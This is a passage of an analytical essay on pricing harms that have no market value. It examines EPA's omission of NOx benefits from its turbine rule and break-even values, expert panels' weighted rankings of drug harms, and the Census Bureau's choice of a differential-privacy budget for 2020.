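EPA argues that its earlier figures gave the public a "false sense of precision". It lists uncertainties about how low concentrations of pollution affect health, what a prevented death is worth and how pollution travels. EPA says using a national average per ton makes these uncertainties worse because it treats every ton as equally harmful wherever it is emitted.

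Some of this is fair. In 2024 EPA had no benefit-per-ton values for turbines and borrowed those for industrial boilers, and it acknowledged that such shortcuts need caution where NOx is concerned. Its publicity could also be bolder than its analysis. A press release for the 2024 standard on PM2.5 promised "as much as $77" in health benefits for every dollar spent. The figures that Lisa Robinson of Harvard gives for the same standard, $590 million in costs and over $22 billion in benefits in 2032, work out at about $37. (Robinson, in *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*, is a critic of EPA's decision.)

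Hubbell and Krupnick, economists at Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, give the fullest reply in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (2026). They argue that uncertainty is a reason to publish ranges, and that EPA has done so for decades. Hubbell led the team that built EPA's software for estimating benefits, so he is defending his own work, but the turbine proposal supports their argument. In it, EPA gave a range and then repeated the calculation with values from two other industries. This lowered the bottom of the range by 10 or 23 per cent, and moved the top down by 8 per cent or up by 11 per cent. An earlier test had compared the shortcut with full modelling of the air. For PM2.5 as a whole, the results were within 30 per cent of each other in four scenarios and within 60 per cent in a fifth. For the particles that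 NOx forms, they were within a factor of two.

Errors of that size justify quoting a wide range, but not omitting the value altogether. The British damage costs for NOx have a far wider range than EPA's, yet the Department for Transport kept using them. The top of EPA's range was little more than three times the bottom, which may have been too narrow, but EPA could have widened it.

The agency also held its cost estimates to a lower standard than its benefit estimates. It lacked data on the cost of combustion controls for smaller turbines, so it used the cost of a different technology and noted that the result was probably too high. Hubbell and Krupnick criticize the analysis for spending only six lines on uncertainty in the costs. This criticism is a little harsh, since other chapters also discuss gaps in the data, but none of these gaps led EPA to withhold a dollar figure.

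Part of the dispute is about the concentration at which the value function for PM2.5 should start. EPA is considering whether to separate benefits above the national air-quality standard from those below it. Suppose the standard is 9 micrograms per cubic metre and a town's average concentration falls from 10 to 8. The whole reduction counts if harm starts at zero, but only half counts if harm starts at the standard. Hubbell and Krupnick reply that the standard is a policy decision and that expert panels have consistently found no safe threshold. They accept that the evidence is less certain below about 8 micrograms, which is again a reason for a wider range.

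### Does leaving a harm out count it as zero?

Leaving a harm out of the money total gives the same result as valuing it at zero dollars. EPA's net saving of $33.8 million to $87.0 million would be the same if NOx did no harm.

Leaving out benefits can reverse a conclusion. Hubbell and Krupnick cite earlier work by their institute on rules that the first Trump administration considered repealing. Counting only the savings to industry favoured repealing a 2016 rule on emissions from oil and gas production, but including the lost benefits showed that repeal would leave society worse off.

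EPA's analysis still includes a table of emissions and a chapter on disease, so the agency can fairly claim that it hasn't ignored the harm by declining to put a money value on it. But anyone who takes only the net saving from the analysis will miss the harm. Robinson warns that omitting the money value gives a false impression that the benefits are zero. She also doubts that the omission will be temporary, because EPA has lost much of the staff and budget it would need to develop better methods.

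The effect of a misleading total depends on how officials use it. Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) points out that the Clean Air Act requires EPA to base turbine limits on the best demonstrated technology, taking its cost into account, rather than on weighing costs against monetised health benefits. A federal court held in 1973 that this requires no quantified cost-benefit analysis. The dollar totals are required by presidential orders, which courts do not enforce. The missing price therefore did not legally determine the turbine limits, and EPA had said in the 2024 proposal too that it was not weighing costs against monetised benefits to set them. The totals still affect how an administration chooses its priorities and defends its rules in public.

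After January, the Clean Air Task Force, the Environmental Defense Fund, the Natural Resources Defense Council, and the Sierra Club petitioned EPA to reconsider and strengthen the rule. In July, EPA corrected technical and typographical errors in the regulatory text of the *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026).

### Break-even analysis

An analyst without an agreed value can work out how large the value would have to be to change the decision. If an option saves M dollars but adds q units of an unpriced harm, it is worthwhile only if each unit does less than

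p* = M / q

of damage. This is the break-even value. The analyst does not need to know the true value, only whether it is above or below p*.

EPA's tables contain the figures for such a calculation. Under its lower assumption about how many efficient turbines companies will build, each year's new turbines save $10.4 million over 30 years and emit an extra 47 tons of NOx a year. If the extra emissions also last 30 years, they total 921 tons when discounted at 3 per cent, like the money. Dividing the savings by the tons gives a break-even value of about $11,300 a ton. Building twice as many turbines doubles both numbers, so the result stays the same. The stricter limits, by contrast, cost money, so they are worthwhile only if a ton does more damage than the break-even value.

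| Each year's new turbines, over 30 years at 3 per cent | Money | NOx per year | Break-even value per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter limits | costs $14.6 million | 115 tons less | $6,500 |
| Relaxed limit | saves $10.4 million | 47 tons more | $11,300 |

The benefits of both parts of the rule therefore exceed their costs only if a ton of NOx does between $6,500 and $11,300 of damage. The 2024 values started at about $26,000 a ton, which would support the stricter limits and count against the relaxed one. The comparison is rough because those values were taken from estimates for boilers and used a different discount rate.

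However, ammonia is also left without a money value. The equipment that removes NOx releases about a tenth of a ton of ammonia for every ton of NOx removed, and ammonia also forms PM2.5. At the 2024 values, this ammonia causes $11,000 to $23,000 of damage for every ton of NOx removed. The benefits of the stricter limits still exceed their costs at both ends of that range.

Carbon dioxide makes a bigger difference. Judging by EPA's fuel figures, the efficient turbines avoid roughly 240 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each extra ton of NOx. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does more than about $60 of damage, the relaxed limit is worthwhile even at the low 2024 value for NOx. EPA leaves carbon dioxide out of its total too, although counting it would support the agency's decision. Because neither pollutant has a money value, the break-even value for each depends on the value given to the other.

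### Reporting the quantity beside the total

A simpler option is to print the unpriced harm in its own unit next to the money total and let the reader weigh them. The following example uses three invented designs for a small power plant.

| Design | Lifetime cost | Lifetime NOx |
|---|---|---|
| P | $40 million | 500 tons |
| Q | $43 million | 300 tons |
| R | $45 million | 350 tons |

Design R costs more than Q and pollutes more, so Q is better whatever a ton of NOx is worth. The choice between P and Q depends on that value. Q costs $3 million more than P and avoids 200 tons, so the break-even value is $15,000 a ton. A table of costs alone would have ranked P first without showing the tradeoff.

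The two columns have to cover the same period, and EPA's do not. Its total counts 30 years of fuel savings for every efficient turbine built by 2032, but its table of emissions stops in 2032. For a turbine that starts up that year, EPA therefore counts 30 years of savings but only one year of extra NOx. EPA also counts the running costs of the stricter limits only through 2032, so the total itself mixes two periods.

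The quantity should also be as close as possible to the harm people care about. Robinson objects that people can learn almost nothing about health from tons of emissions, because the effect depends on who breathes the pollution. EPA could have dropped the disputed dollar values and still estimated deaths and hospital admissions, with ranges. For the 2024 standard on PM2.5, the estimates for 2032 were $590 million in costs and at least 2,000 deaths averted. That is at most $295,000 for each death averted, even if the standard had no other benefits. Readers can judge whether that is worth paying without accepting EPA's value of $12.8 million for each death averted.

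## Sixteen harms of drugs scored by an expert panel

When harms have no agreed price and have not been measured well enough to calculate one, experts can still put them on a common scale by judging them directly. *Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010) reports on a panel that met for one day in June 2010 and scored 20 legal and illegal drugs on 16 harms. Nine of these harms affect the user, including death, dependence and the loss of a job or a home. The other seven affect other people and include injury, crime, family breakdown and economic cost.

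The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, which advises the British government, chose the 16 harms in 2009. The Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs, a new group outside government, did the scoring with two invited specialists in newly available drugs. The scores therefore had no official standing, although the list of harms had some.

### No harm at 0, the worst drug at 100

For each harm, the panel gave 100 points to the drug it judged the worst, with 0 meaning no harm. It scored the other drugs in between, so that a drug with 50 points does half as much harm as the worst one. Members settled every score in open discussion.

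Nutt and colleagues call this a ratio scale because its zero means no harm. But the panel must also be able to judge when one drug does half as much harm as another. That is feasible for a drug's direct lethality, which the study defines as the ratio of a lethal dose to a standard one. It is much harder for "community" harm, which combines a decline in social cohesion with a decline in the community's reputation.

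The lower anchor is fixed, but the upper one comes from the drugs under comparison, as in local scaling. If a drug twice as lethal as heroin is added to the list, heroin's lethality score falls from 100 to 50, even though heroin is no safer than before.

The upper anchors also have no values in each harm's own units. A score of 100 for crime means roughly "as much crime as heroin caused in Britain in 2010", with no figure for how much that was. If heroin-related crime halved over the next decade, a new panel could still give heroin 100 for crime, and the two sets of scores would show no change.

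### Swing weighting with two harms

A score of 100 on one harm can be far worse than a score of 100 on another, so the panel also weighted the harms, using a method called swing weighting. Two of the 16 harms are enough to illustrate it. Direct mortality is the risk that a dose itself kills, and indirect mortality covers lives shortened by road accidents, lung cancer, HIV or suicide.

1. The panel imagines each harm rising from 0 to 100, and asks how big that difference is and how much it matters.
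2. It gives 100 to the swing that matters more, which was indirect mortality.
3. It judges the other swing as a share of the first. Direct mortality got 80.
4. Dividing both numbers by their sum, 180, gives weights of 0.444 for direct and 0.556 for indirect mortality.
5. Each drug's scores are multiplied by these weights and added.

(The article swaps the two harms when it describes the multiplication, but its final weights of 5.1 and 6.4 per cent have the right ratio.)

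Suppose drug X scores 100 for direct mortality and 40 for indirect mortality, while drug Y scores 40 and 80. A third drug has the top score of 100 for indirect mortality. X's total is 0.444 × 100 + 0.556 × 40 = 66.7, and Y's is 62.2, so X is more harmful. If a drug that causes twice as much direct mortality as X but no other harm is added, the direct mortality scores of X and Y fall to 50 and 20.

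| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Original drugs, swings of 80 and 100 | **66.7** | 62.2 |
| Deadlier drug added, swings still 80 and 100 | 44.4 | **53.3** |
| Deadlier drug added, swings of 160 and 100 | **46.2** | 43.1 |

Keeping the old weights reverses the order. Raising the weight on direct mortality from 80 to 160, to match its doubled range, puts X ahead again. This correction follows from the algebra in the first section, but here the panel has to make it by judgment.

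### Do people change their weights enough?

As the first section noted, people usually adjust weights too little when the range changes. Monat describes a 1976 experiment in which Levin, Kim and Corry had college students judge other students by their mid-term and final exam marks. Changing the range of marks did not affect the weights. In 1991, Beattie and Baron found that the range affected the weights in only one of their six experiments. That experiment used arbitrary scales for leadership and interpersonal skills, which participants could not relate to anything they knew, so they had only the stated range to go on.

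Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt had students weight the features of apartments and of sites for natural gas plants, and found that the weights hardly changed when the options did. They suggest that people already have a plausible range in mind and see no reason to revise it when someone adds an odd option. If so, ratings of importance might be sound as long as the analyst uses that same range. But von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, also collected weights based on people's intuitive ranges and found them no better than the other weights.

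Swing weighting helps because the question states the range, but Stewart and Ely still found large errors when they used it to compare pollution controls in 1984. In the example above, the weight on direct mortality has to rise from 80 to more than 133 for X to stay ahead of Y. If people make only 62 per cent of the required change, as the index of 0.62 in the first section suggests, the panel would raise the weight only to about 130 and rank the drugs in the wrong order.

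Swing weights may also be too equal. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, cite earlier research in which people who used the method gave too much weight to minor attributes and too little to major ones, probably because they started from the 100 points of the most important attribute and did not adjust far enough from it. In their own experiment with 336 people, the weights from explicit trade-offs were similarly affected by which attribute the questions used as the point of comparison. Using both the most and the least important attribute reduced the effect.

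A facilitated group of experts who argue over each number may do better than students. The drug studies do not report any test of this.

### Why alcohol came first

Alcohol had the highest total in the British study, well ahead of heroin and crack cocaine.

| Drug | Harm to users (maximum 46) | Harm to others (maximum 54) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 26 | 46 | 72 |
| Heroin | 34 | 21 | 55 |
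| Crack cocaine | 37 | 17 | 54 |
| Methamphetamine | 32 | 1 | 33 |

Cocaine followed with 27 points and tobacco with 26. Cannabis had 20, ecstasy 9, and mushrooms came last. The totals had almost no correlation (0.04) with the drugs' classes under British law. Alcohol came fourth for harm to users, so its first place overall depends on its harm to others and on the 54 per cent weight given to that harm.

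That weight depends largely on one comparison. The panel first set weights within groups of related harms, then compared the worst harm to users, indirect mortality, with the worst harm to others, economic cost. In the final weights, economic cost has 12.8 per cent and indirect mortality 6.4, so the panel judged the swing in economic cost to be twice as serious as the swing in indirect mortality. If it had judged them equally serious, harms to users would have received about 63 per cent of the total weight, and alcohol would still have come first. If it had judged indirect mortality about a third more serious than economic cost, crack would have tied with alcohol.

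Nutt and colleagues tested the weights by changing them on a computer. Crack takes first place once harm to users carries nearly 70 per cent of the weight, and the table confirms this. As shares of the maximum, alcohol scores 57 for users and 85 for others, while crack scores 80 and 31. The totals are equal when

57u + 85(1 − u) = 80u + 31(1 − u),

which gives a weight on users, u, of about 0.7. Heroin overtakes alcohol if the weight on either kind of mortality rises by more than 15 percentage points, which would at least triple it. Tobacco comes first only if the weight on direct physical damage, such as cirrhosis and strokes, rises from about 4 per cent to just over 70.

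Nutt and colleagues conclude that the model is very stable, but add that combinations of modest changes can shift the ranking substantially. The tests they report vary only the weights, although the scores are also judgements.

### Later panels

At least four more groups of experts have since used the method.

| Study | Panel | Drugs | Harms | Most harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, 2015 | 40 experts from 21 countries | 20 | 16 | Alcohol 72, heroin 55, crack 50 |
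| Australia, 2019 | 25 experts | 22 | 16 | Alcohol 77, crystal methamphetamine 66, heroin 58 |
| New Zealand, 2023 | Two panels, one for ages 12 to 17 | 23 | 17 | Alcohol, methamphetamine |
| United States, 2026 | 17 experts | 19 | 18 | Fentanyl 90, methamphetamine 84, crack 83 |

The panel in *European rating of drug harms* (van Amsterdam, Nutt and colleagues, 2015) included scientists, addiction workers and policy makers. It kept the British list of harms but cut the weight on crime from 10.2 to 2.9 per cent. The panel in *The Australian drug harms ranking study* (Bonomo, Norman and colleagues, 2019) included emergency doctors, a police officer, a magistrate and a specialist in Aboriginal health.

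In *The New Zealand drug harms ranking study*, Crossin, Cleland and colleagues (2023) added spiritual harm and harm between generations. The New Zealand Drug Foundation says that these additions reflect a Māori worldview, and that the panel scored each drug as people typically use it.

The American panel met in July 2024. Broman and colleagues (2026), in *US drug policy does not align with experts' rankings of drug harms*, report that the organisers sent 45 invitations, some to people they knew. Three of the 17 members had used drugs and recovered. The panel added withdrawal and legal consequences to the list of harms, and alcohol dropped to fifth place with 73 points.

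The American and British scores cannot be meaningfully compared, because each panel had its own upper anchors and weights. This applies both to alcohol, whose score is almost the same in the two countries, and to heroin, which scored 82 in the United States and 55 in Britain. The American panel gave the 100 for direct mortality to fentanyl, which the British panel did not score, and this lowered the score for prescription opioids to 50.

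The panels may not have measured the same thing. The American members took a drug's number of users into account when they scored harm to users. Phillips, who ran the meeting, told them that earlier panels had done so too. But the Australian study states that its panel ignored the number of users for these harms, and the 2010 article mentions numbers of users only when discussing harms to others.

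### What agreement between panels can prove

The American totals correlate at 0.87 with the British totals, 0.85 with the European, 0.89 with the Australian and 0.72 with New Zealand's. Broman and colleagues take this as evidence that the findings are valid, since they now combine the judgements of more than 100 experts.

The experts were not independent, however. All the panels started from the same list of harms and used the same procedure. Phillips helped run the British study, and he and Nutt guided the European experts through the method. Nutt and two decision analysts, Gordon and Sharry, ran the Australian workshop, and all three co-wrote the New Zealand study. *Assessment of drug harm by final-year medical students and ChatGPT* (2026) reports that one senior author took part in all five rankings it reviews, and gives this as a likely reason for their consistency.

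The European scores are suspiciously close to the British ones. Of 320 scores, 293 are identical. Some matches are expected because every harm has a drug scored at 100 and many drugs cause no harm of some kinds. But for the two kinds of mortality and the two kinds of physical damage, all 80 scores are identical. Van Amsterdam and colleagues write that nobody briefed the experts on the earlier scores, although two of the 40 had sat on the British panel. Forty people starting afresh would surely have scored some drug a few points higher or lower. Whatever the explanation, the correlation of 0.993 between the two sets of totals is poor evidence that either is right.

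Panels with different values can also produce similar totals. The European panel judged the harm that alcohol does to families to be four times as serious as the crime associated with heroin. Under the British panel's weights, it was slightly less serious than that crime. The panels differed by a factor of nearly five on this central trade-off, but both ranked alcohol, heroin and crack as the most harmful drugs because these score highly on many harms.

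Comparison with outside data is a better test. For five drugs, the British scores for direct mortality correlate at 0.98 or higher with death statistics, and those for dependence correlate at 0.95 with an American survey. The mortality scores correlate less strongly, at 0.66, with the safety ratios of 12 substances. These results are encouraging, but the two harms carry less than 11 per cent of the total weight. Injury, crime, family adversity and economic cost together carry 43 per cent, and the study includes no such check for them. Nutt and colleagues also acknowledge that no data can show that the weights are right.

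Another test is to collect judgements from people who haven't discussed them first. *Ranking the Harm of Psychoactive Drugs Including Prescription Analgesics* used questionnaires to survey German addiction doctors, 101 in one survey and 36 in another. In a later German study, *Differences between users' and addiction medicine experts' harm and benefit assessments*, applying the European panel's weights made no relevant difference to the order of the drugs, whether doctors or drug users gave the ratings. The medical students in the 2026 study, like ChatGPT, rated heroin, crack and fentanyl among the worst for users. They rated cannabis and psychedelics as more harmful than ChatGPT did, and alcohol as less harmful.

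Peter Cohen, a Dutch drug researcher, doubts that more raters would help. In *The concept of 'drug harms'*, he welcomes the challenge to existing drug laws but argues that experts cannot validly rank harm without a quantified definition of it. His argument is too strong for lethality, which has a measurable definition, but it fits community harm well.

### The case against a single ranking

Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011) give the most thorough critique in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*. They object first that the British total combines harm to users, measured per person, with harm to others, measured mostly for the whole country. Tobacco scores 26 and GHB, a sedative, scores 19, which implies that tobacco does only about a third more harm. But Britain had 8.5 million smokers and about 50,000 GHB users. The panel judged the two drugs equally harmful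 to each user, so by its own scores tobacco does 170 times as much harm to users in total.

Bonomo and colleagues responded by multiplying each drug's scores for harm to users by the share of Australians who use it. Alcohol stayed first and cigarettes rose to second. Cannabis rose from 13th to fourth, and fentanyls, which few Australians take, fell from fourth to 17th. (The article's discussion gives their original rank as third, but they are fourth by its scores.) The correction is rough because it counts anyone who used cannabis in the past year but only risky drinkers and daily smokers. Still, these large moves show that the choice between harm per user and total harm affects the ranking far more than most of the weight changes the panels tested.

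Caulkins and colleagues also point out that many harms depend on the law. Small illegal methamphetamine laboratories pollute their surroundings, and this pollution would stop if the drug were legal. Banning alcohol would not remove all the harm it does, and in the United States of the 1920s a ban led to gang violence. A government therefore needs to know how much the harm would change under a different law, which a drug's current total doesn't show. The American study makes this problem worse by counting prison and criminal records as harms of a drug, then comparing the totals with the legal schedules and treating the weak correlation of −0.26 as evidence against the schedules.

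Drugs also interact, but the panel scored each one alone. A person who takes mephedrone, a stimulant, may well drink alcohol at the same time. A government that banned every drug with a score above 40 would ban crack (54) but allow powder cocaine (27), which people can easily make into crack.

Even adding the scores is questionable. Dependence matters little if a substance is otherwise harmless, and a poison that nobody wants to take is no great threat to society. The danger comes from dependence and toxicity together, and a weighted sum misses this interaction, as it does with the air pollutants in the first section.

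In his published reply, quoted by Medical Xpress (2011), Nutt says the analysis "ain't perfect but is nevertheless good enough to be useful". He adds that politicians are used to such estimates, since every legal classification already reduces a drug's harms to a single point on a scale. This is a fair defence of ranking drugs openly, because an official who classifies a drug without scores has also weighed its harms, but nobody can check how. It does not justify adding harm per user to total harm, which the Australian reanalysis shows a panel can avoid. The 2010 article had listed legal status, combined use and the benefits of drugs as limitations.

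Caulkins and colleagues propose a table with drugs in rows, harms in columns, and no total score. Each drug would need at least two rows, one for its harms under current law and one forecasting its harms under a different law. Van Amsterdam and colleagues accept that considering legal status, benefits and interactions would refine the analysis, but think it would be very hard. They also defend the single score as a clear and simple guide for policy makers. Their panel, like the British, Australian and American ones, scored drugs only under the laws then in force.

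## Privacy loss in the 2020 United States census

Loss of privacy is harder to measure than most of the harms covered so far. The delivery robot's operator counted the people recorded on camera, which gives a blurred figure at a bus stop the same weight as a recognisable patient leaving a clinic. For the 2020 census, the United States Census Bureau used differential privacy, a method from computer science that adds random errors, or noise, to statistics before publication. Its native unit is epsilon (ε), a parameter that limits how much the published figures can reveal about any one person. A higher value allows them to reveal more.

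### How tables can expose a person

Federal law forbids the Census Bureau from publishing anything that identifies a respondent, but even totals can reveal a person's answers. If one table shows a single Asian resident on a block and another gives the ages of the block's Asian residents, readers can learn that person's age.

The Census Bureau released about 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (Abowd and Hawes, 2022) describes how Bureau staff used a small part of them to reconstruct the individual records behind the tables. Of the reconstructed records, 91.8 per cent matched the confidential ones on block, sex, race, Hispanic origin and age (for most adults, within a band of a few years). The Bureau had tried to prevent this by swapping some households with similar ones nearby. It swapped households mainly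 in the smallest blocks, those with fewer than ten people, but 74 per cent of the reconstructed records there still matched.

A match does no harm by itself, since the reconstructed records have no names. To identify people, an attacker would have to link the records to another list, such as a commercial database of names and addresses. Abowd and Hawes argue that such lists are now common and that the old protections are inadequate against them.

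### What epsilon bounds

Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022), in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*, give the definition. Take two databases, x and x′, that differ in one person's record. A randomised method M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set E of possible outputs,

P(M(x) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) ∈ E).

In words, changing one person's answers can make any published result at most e^ε times as likely.

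Suppose a village has four residents over 85 if Alice is one of them and three if she isn't. The statistics office adds a random whole number k to the count, chosen with probability proportional to e^(−ε|k|), and publishes the figure 7. Then k was 3 if Alice is over 85 and 4 if she isn't. Since 3 is e^ε times as likely as 4, the published figure multiplies the odds that she is over 85 by e^ε. The published count is off by about four people on average when ε is 0.25 and by less than one when ε is 1.

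The ratio also limits how much the publication can strengthen a suspicion. An attacker who already knows everyone else's answers, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Alice is over 85, starts with odds of 1 to 9. The publication can multiply those odds by at most e^ε.

| ε | Largest ratio, e^ε | Highest level a 10 per cent suspicion can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.28 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
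| 2 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 4 | 55 | 86% |
| 10.3 | 29,700 | 99.97% |
| 17.14 | 27.8 million | 99.99997% |

The last row is the value the Bureau adopted for its file on persons. At that level, the guarantee allows near certainty about Alice.

### Why epsilon does not measure damage

Epsilon resembles a ratio scale, but an epsilon of 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as an epsilon of 2. It has a true zero, at which a person's answers have no effect on the published statistics. Statisticians can also treat it as a budget, because the privacy losses from separate tables add up to a limit on the total. In the table, a step from 1 to 2 nearly doubles the highest level the suspicion can reach, from 23 to 45 per cent, while a step from 17 to 18 leaves it practically unchanged. If the limit is instead measured by the ratio e^ε, each step multiplies it by about 2.7, so the later step is far larger in absolute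 terms. A straight-line value function from 0 to 20 would count the two steps as equally harmful, which the definition of epsilon does not justify.

Epsilon is also a worst case, and the actual privacy loss is usually far smaller. The Bureau tracked privacy loss with a related parameter, ρ, which also limits the average. For the persons file ρ was 2.56, so the logarithm of the ratio averages at most 2.56, which corresponds to a factor of about 13 rather than 27.8 million. A factor of 13 would still raise a correct suspicion from 10 per cent to 59 per cent, but only for an attacker who knows everyone else's answers.

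Converting ρ to ε requires a further choice. The Bureau allowed a probability δ of up to one in ten billion that the limit fails. The standard conversion is

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)),

which gives 17.9 for the persons file (the Bureau's slightly tighter calculation gives 17.14). Allowing a one-in-a-million failure instead would lower the figure to 14.5 for exactly the same noise.

The figure leaves out the population of each state and the number of housing units on each block, which the Bureau published exactly. Abowd and colleagues explain that publishing an exact count amounts to infinite privacy loss, and that their accounting excludes it. Publishing the exact population of Texas is unlikely to harm anyone, so an infinite ε can go with negligible harm.

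The damage depends on which fact leaks, who learns it, and what they do with it. A landlord who learns a tenant's age may do nothing, but one who learns that extra people live in the flat may evict the family. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) makes the related point that the definition of differential privacy controls differences between outputs globally, without singling out the important ones.

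ε also does not limit harm to groups. *The Census Bureau's Eyebrow-Raising Justification for Sweeping 2030 Changes* describes draft documents, obtained by Talking Points Memo, in which the Bureau cites the internment of Japanese Americans as a case where the government relied on census data. Officials can use accurate totals to find a neighbourhood where a group lives without learning any one person's answers, and differential privacy is designed to allow accurate totals.

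### How the committee chose 19.61

The Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee, a group of senior Bureau staff, was responsible for choosing ε. Between October 2019 and April 2021, the Bureau applied successive versions of its method to the 2010 census and published the results so that users could compare them with the original figures. It used the 2010 data because adjusting the settings to the 2020 answers would itself have leaked information about them.

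| Release | ε, persons | ε, housing | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 rehearsal | – | – | 0.25 |
| October 2019, May 2020 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| September and November 2020 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| April 2021 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| Adopted in June 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 |

The Bureau's April 2021 newsletter gives 0.5 for housing in all four earlier releases. The sums overstate the total because the two limits are very unlikely to fail together. Converting both parts of the April budget at once gives 11.14 instead of 12.2.

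Users found the early releases too inaccurate. The Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) explains that staff had held the budget low and roughly constant to isolate the effect of improvements to the method. They then set a target for drawing voting districts. In at least 95 per cent of areas, the population share of the largest racial or ethnic group had to be within five percentage points of its share in the original data. Staff searched over more than 600 runs for the smallest budget that met this target and arrived at the April values.

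The Bureau treated accuracy as a fixed requirement and privacy as a goal to pursue within it, whereas the usual approach is to fix the privacy budget and make the data as accurate as that budget allows.

The April release drew 48 detailed comments. Users objected that the data had become less accurate for tribal areas, and that errors differed between large and small places and between diverse and homogeneous ones. They also wanted better figures for race, towns and vacant homes. The Census Bureau (2021) responded by improving the method and raising ε to 19.61. It refused requests for nearly perfect figures for each block, which would have defeated the protection. The committee met for a total of four and a half hours over six days to decide. In its announcement, the Bureau matched each increase with a complaint about accuracy but did not estimate what harm the extra privacy loss might do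 to anyone.

Protection of a person's location improved between April and the final settings, even though the total privacy loss rose from 12.2 to 19.61. A reader who compared only the totals would miss this. Figures for single blocks, which matter most for hiding where someone lives, received about half of the persons budget in April and 4 per cent in the final settings. The ρ allocated to them fell from about 0.53 to 0.10, although the total ρ more than doubled.

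When the Bureau applied the final settings to the 2010 data, the average error in a county's population was 1.75 people. The Bureau estimated the error from missing people or counting them twice at 964. For blocks, the two errors were similar, at 4.8 and 5.4. On average, the method subtracted 2.9 people from the counts of the most diverse fifth of block groups (clusters of neighbouring blocks) and added 1.7 to those of the least diverse fifth. This bias comes from a rule against negative counts, which the Bureau applied after adding the noise.

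Outside researchers also disputed the method's privacy protections. *Census TopDown* (2022), a study of the effects on redistricting, calls the method's overall privacy guarantees poorly understood. Alabama sued to block the new method, but the lawsuit did not stop it, and states drew their districts with the noisy data.

### Balancing accuracy against privacy

The committee's procedure can find the cheapest way to reach an accuracy target, but not whether the target is worth its cost in privacy. Abowd, who was then the Bureau's chief scientist, had proposed an answer with the economist Ian Schmutte. In *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2019), they treat the information in confidential data as a scarce resource. An agency should raise ε until the benefit to society of a little more accuracy equals the cost of a little more privacy loss.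 If B(ε) is the total value of the accuracy that a given ε allows, and C(ε) the total cost of the privacy loss, the best choice satisfies

B′(ε) = C′(ε).

Everyone gets the same published statistics and the same ε, so B and C add up the values of the whole population.

Only the technical part of the data this requires is available. In one experiment, Abowd and colleagues raised ρ for the persons file by 10 per cent, which adds about 1 to ε, and average errors fell by roughly 3 per cent. The next step is to value that reduction in error. The census guides the distribution of at least $675 billion of federal money a year, so an analyst could estimate how much goes to the wrong places. But a misdirected dollar still reaches somebody, so society loses only the difference between the good it does there and the good it would have done elsewhere. The census is also used to draw voting districts,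 and the value of drawing them fairly is even harder to estimate.

The largest gap is the monetary cost of privacy loss. If the 3 per cent improvement were worth $33 million, an invented figure, that would be ten cents for each of about 330 million people. The increase in ε would then be worthwhile only if the average person valued the lost protection at less than ten cents. Nobody buys or sells units of ε, and a survey would have to ask people to price a change from 17 to 18 in ε, which is a worst-case logarithm. Abowd and Schmutte conclude that progress depends on better evidence of what people would pay for privacy and for accuracy.

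### The gift-card experiment

People do not seem to have a stable price even for a simpler kind of privacy. In *What Is Privacy Worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) offered mall shoppers two gift cards, an anonymous one worth $10 and one worth $12 whose purchases the researchers would link to the shopper's name.

Some shoppers received the anonymous $10 card and could swap it for the $12 card. About 52 per cent kept it, giving up $2 to stay anonymous. Others received the $12 card and could swap it for the anonymous one, but only about 10 per cent did. Both groups chose between the same two cards, yet the first was about five times as likely to choose anonymity. Other groups started with neither card and picked one. About 42 per cent chose the anonymous card when the researchers listed it first, and 27 per cent when they listed it second.

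The dollar value people put on privacy therefore depends on whether they already have it when an analyst asks. At $2, about half of those who start with privacy refuse to sell it, and nine in ten of those who start without it refuse to buy it. A survey about the census could ask how much people would accept to give up some protection or how much they would pay to gain it, and the answers might pass the ten-cent threshold under one question but not the other. The British value of a prevented death is based on willingness to pay, which assumes that people start without the protection.

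The first question seems better for the census, because the law requires people to answer and promises them confidentiality in return. The choice of question depends on who is entitled to the data, which more surveys could not settle. Shoppers' purchases also differ from census answers, so the $2 is weak evidence of the price of census privacy. But the experiment does show that an authorised anchor would have to include the starting point along with the price.

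### The 2030 census after the ban on noise

The Bureau has since had to abandon the method. On 4 June 2026 its parent department, the Department of Commerce, issued *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that forbids adding noise to any statistical product. The Bureau must instead prefer "coarsening", which means publishing less detail, for example by rounding or combining groups. It may withhold figures only as a last resort. According to The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026), Bureau leaders interpret the ban as also covering household swapping, so they cannot return to the method used in 2010.

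The order makes accurate information the department's primary objective. In Montana Public Radio's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), a spokesperson told NPR that indiscriminate use of noise had undermined confidence in the statistics, but gave no examples when asked. In the same report, Abowd predicts that coarsening will drastically reduce the detail in the 2030 redistricting data and that most mapmakers would find the result unusable. Abowd designed the system that the order abolishes, but the Census Bureau also expects to publish less, and its *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) acknowledges that the permitted methods can reduce detail, especially for small areas and groups.

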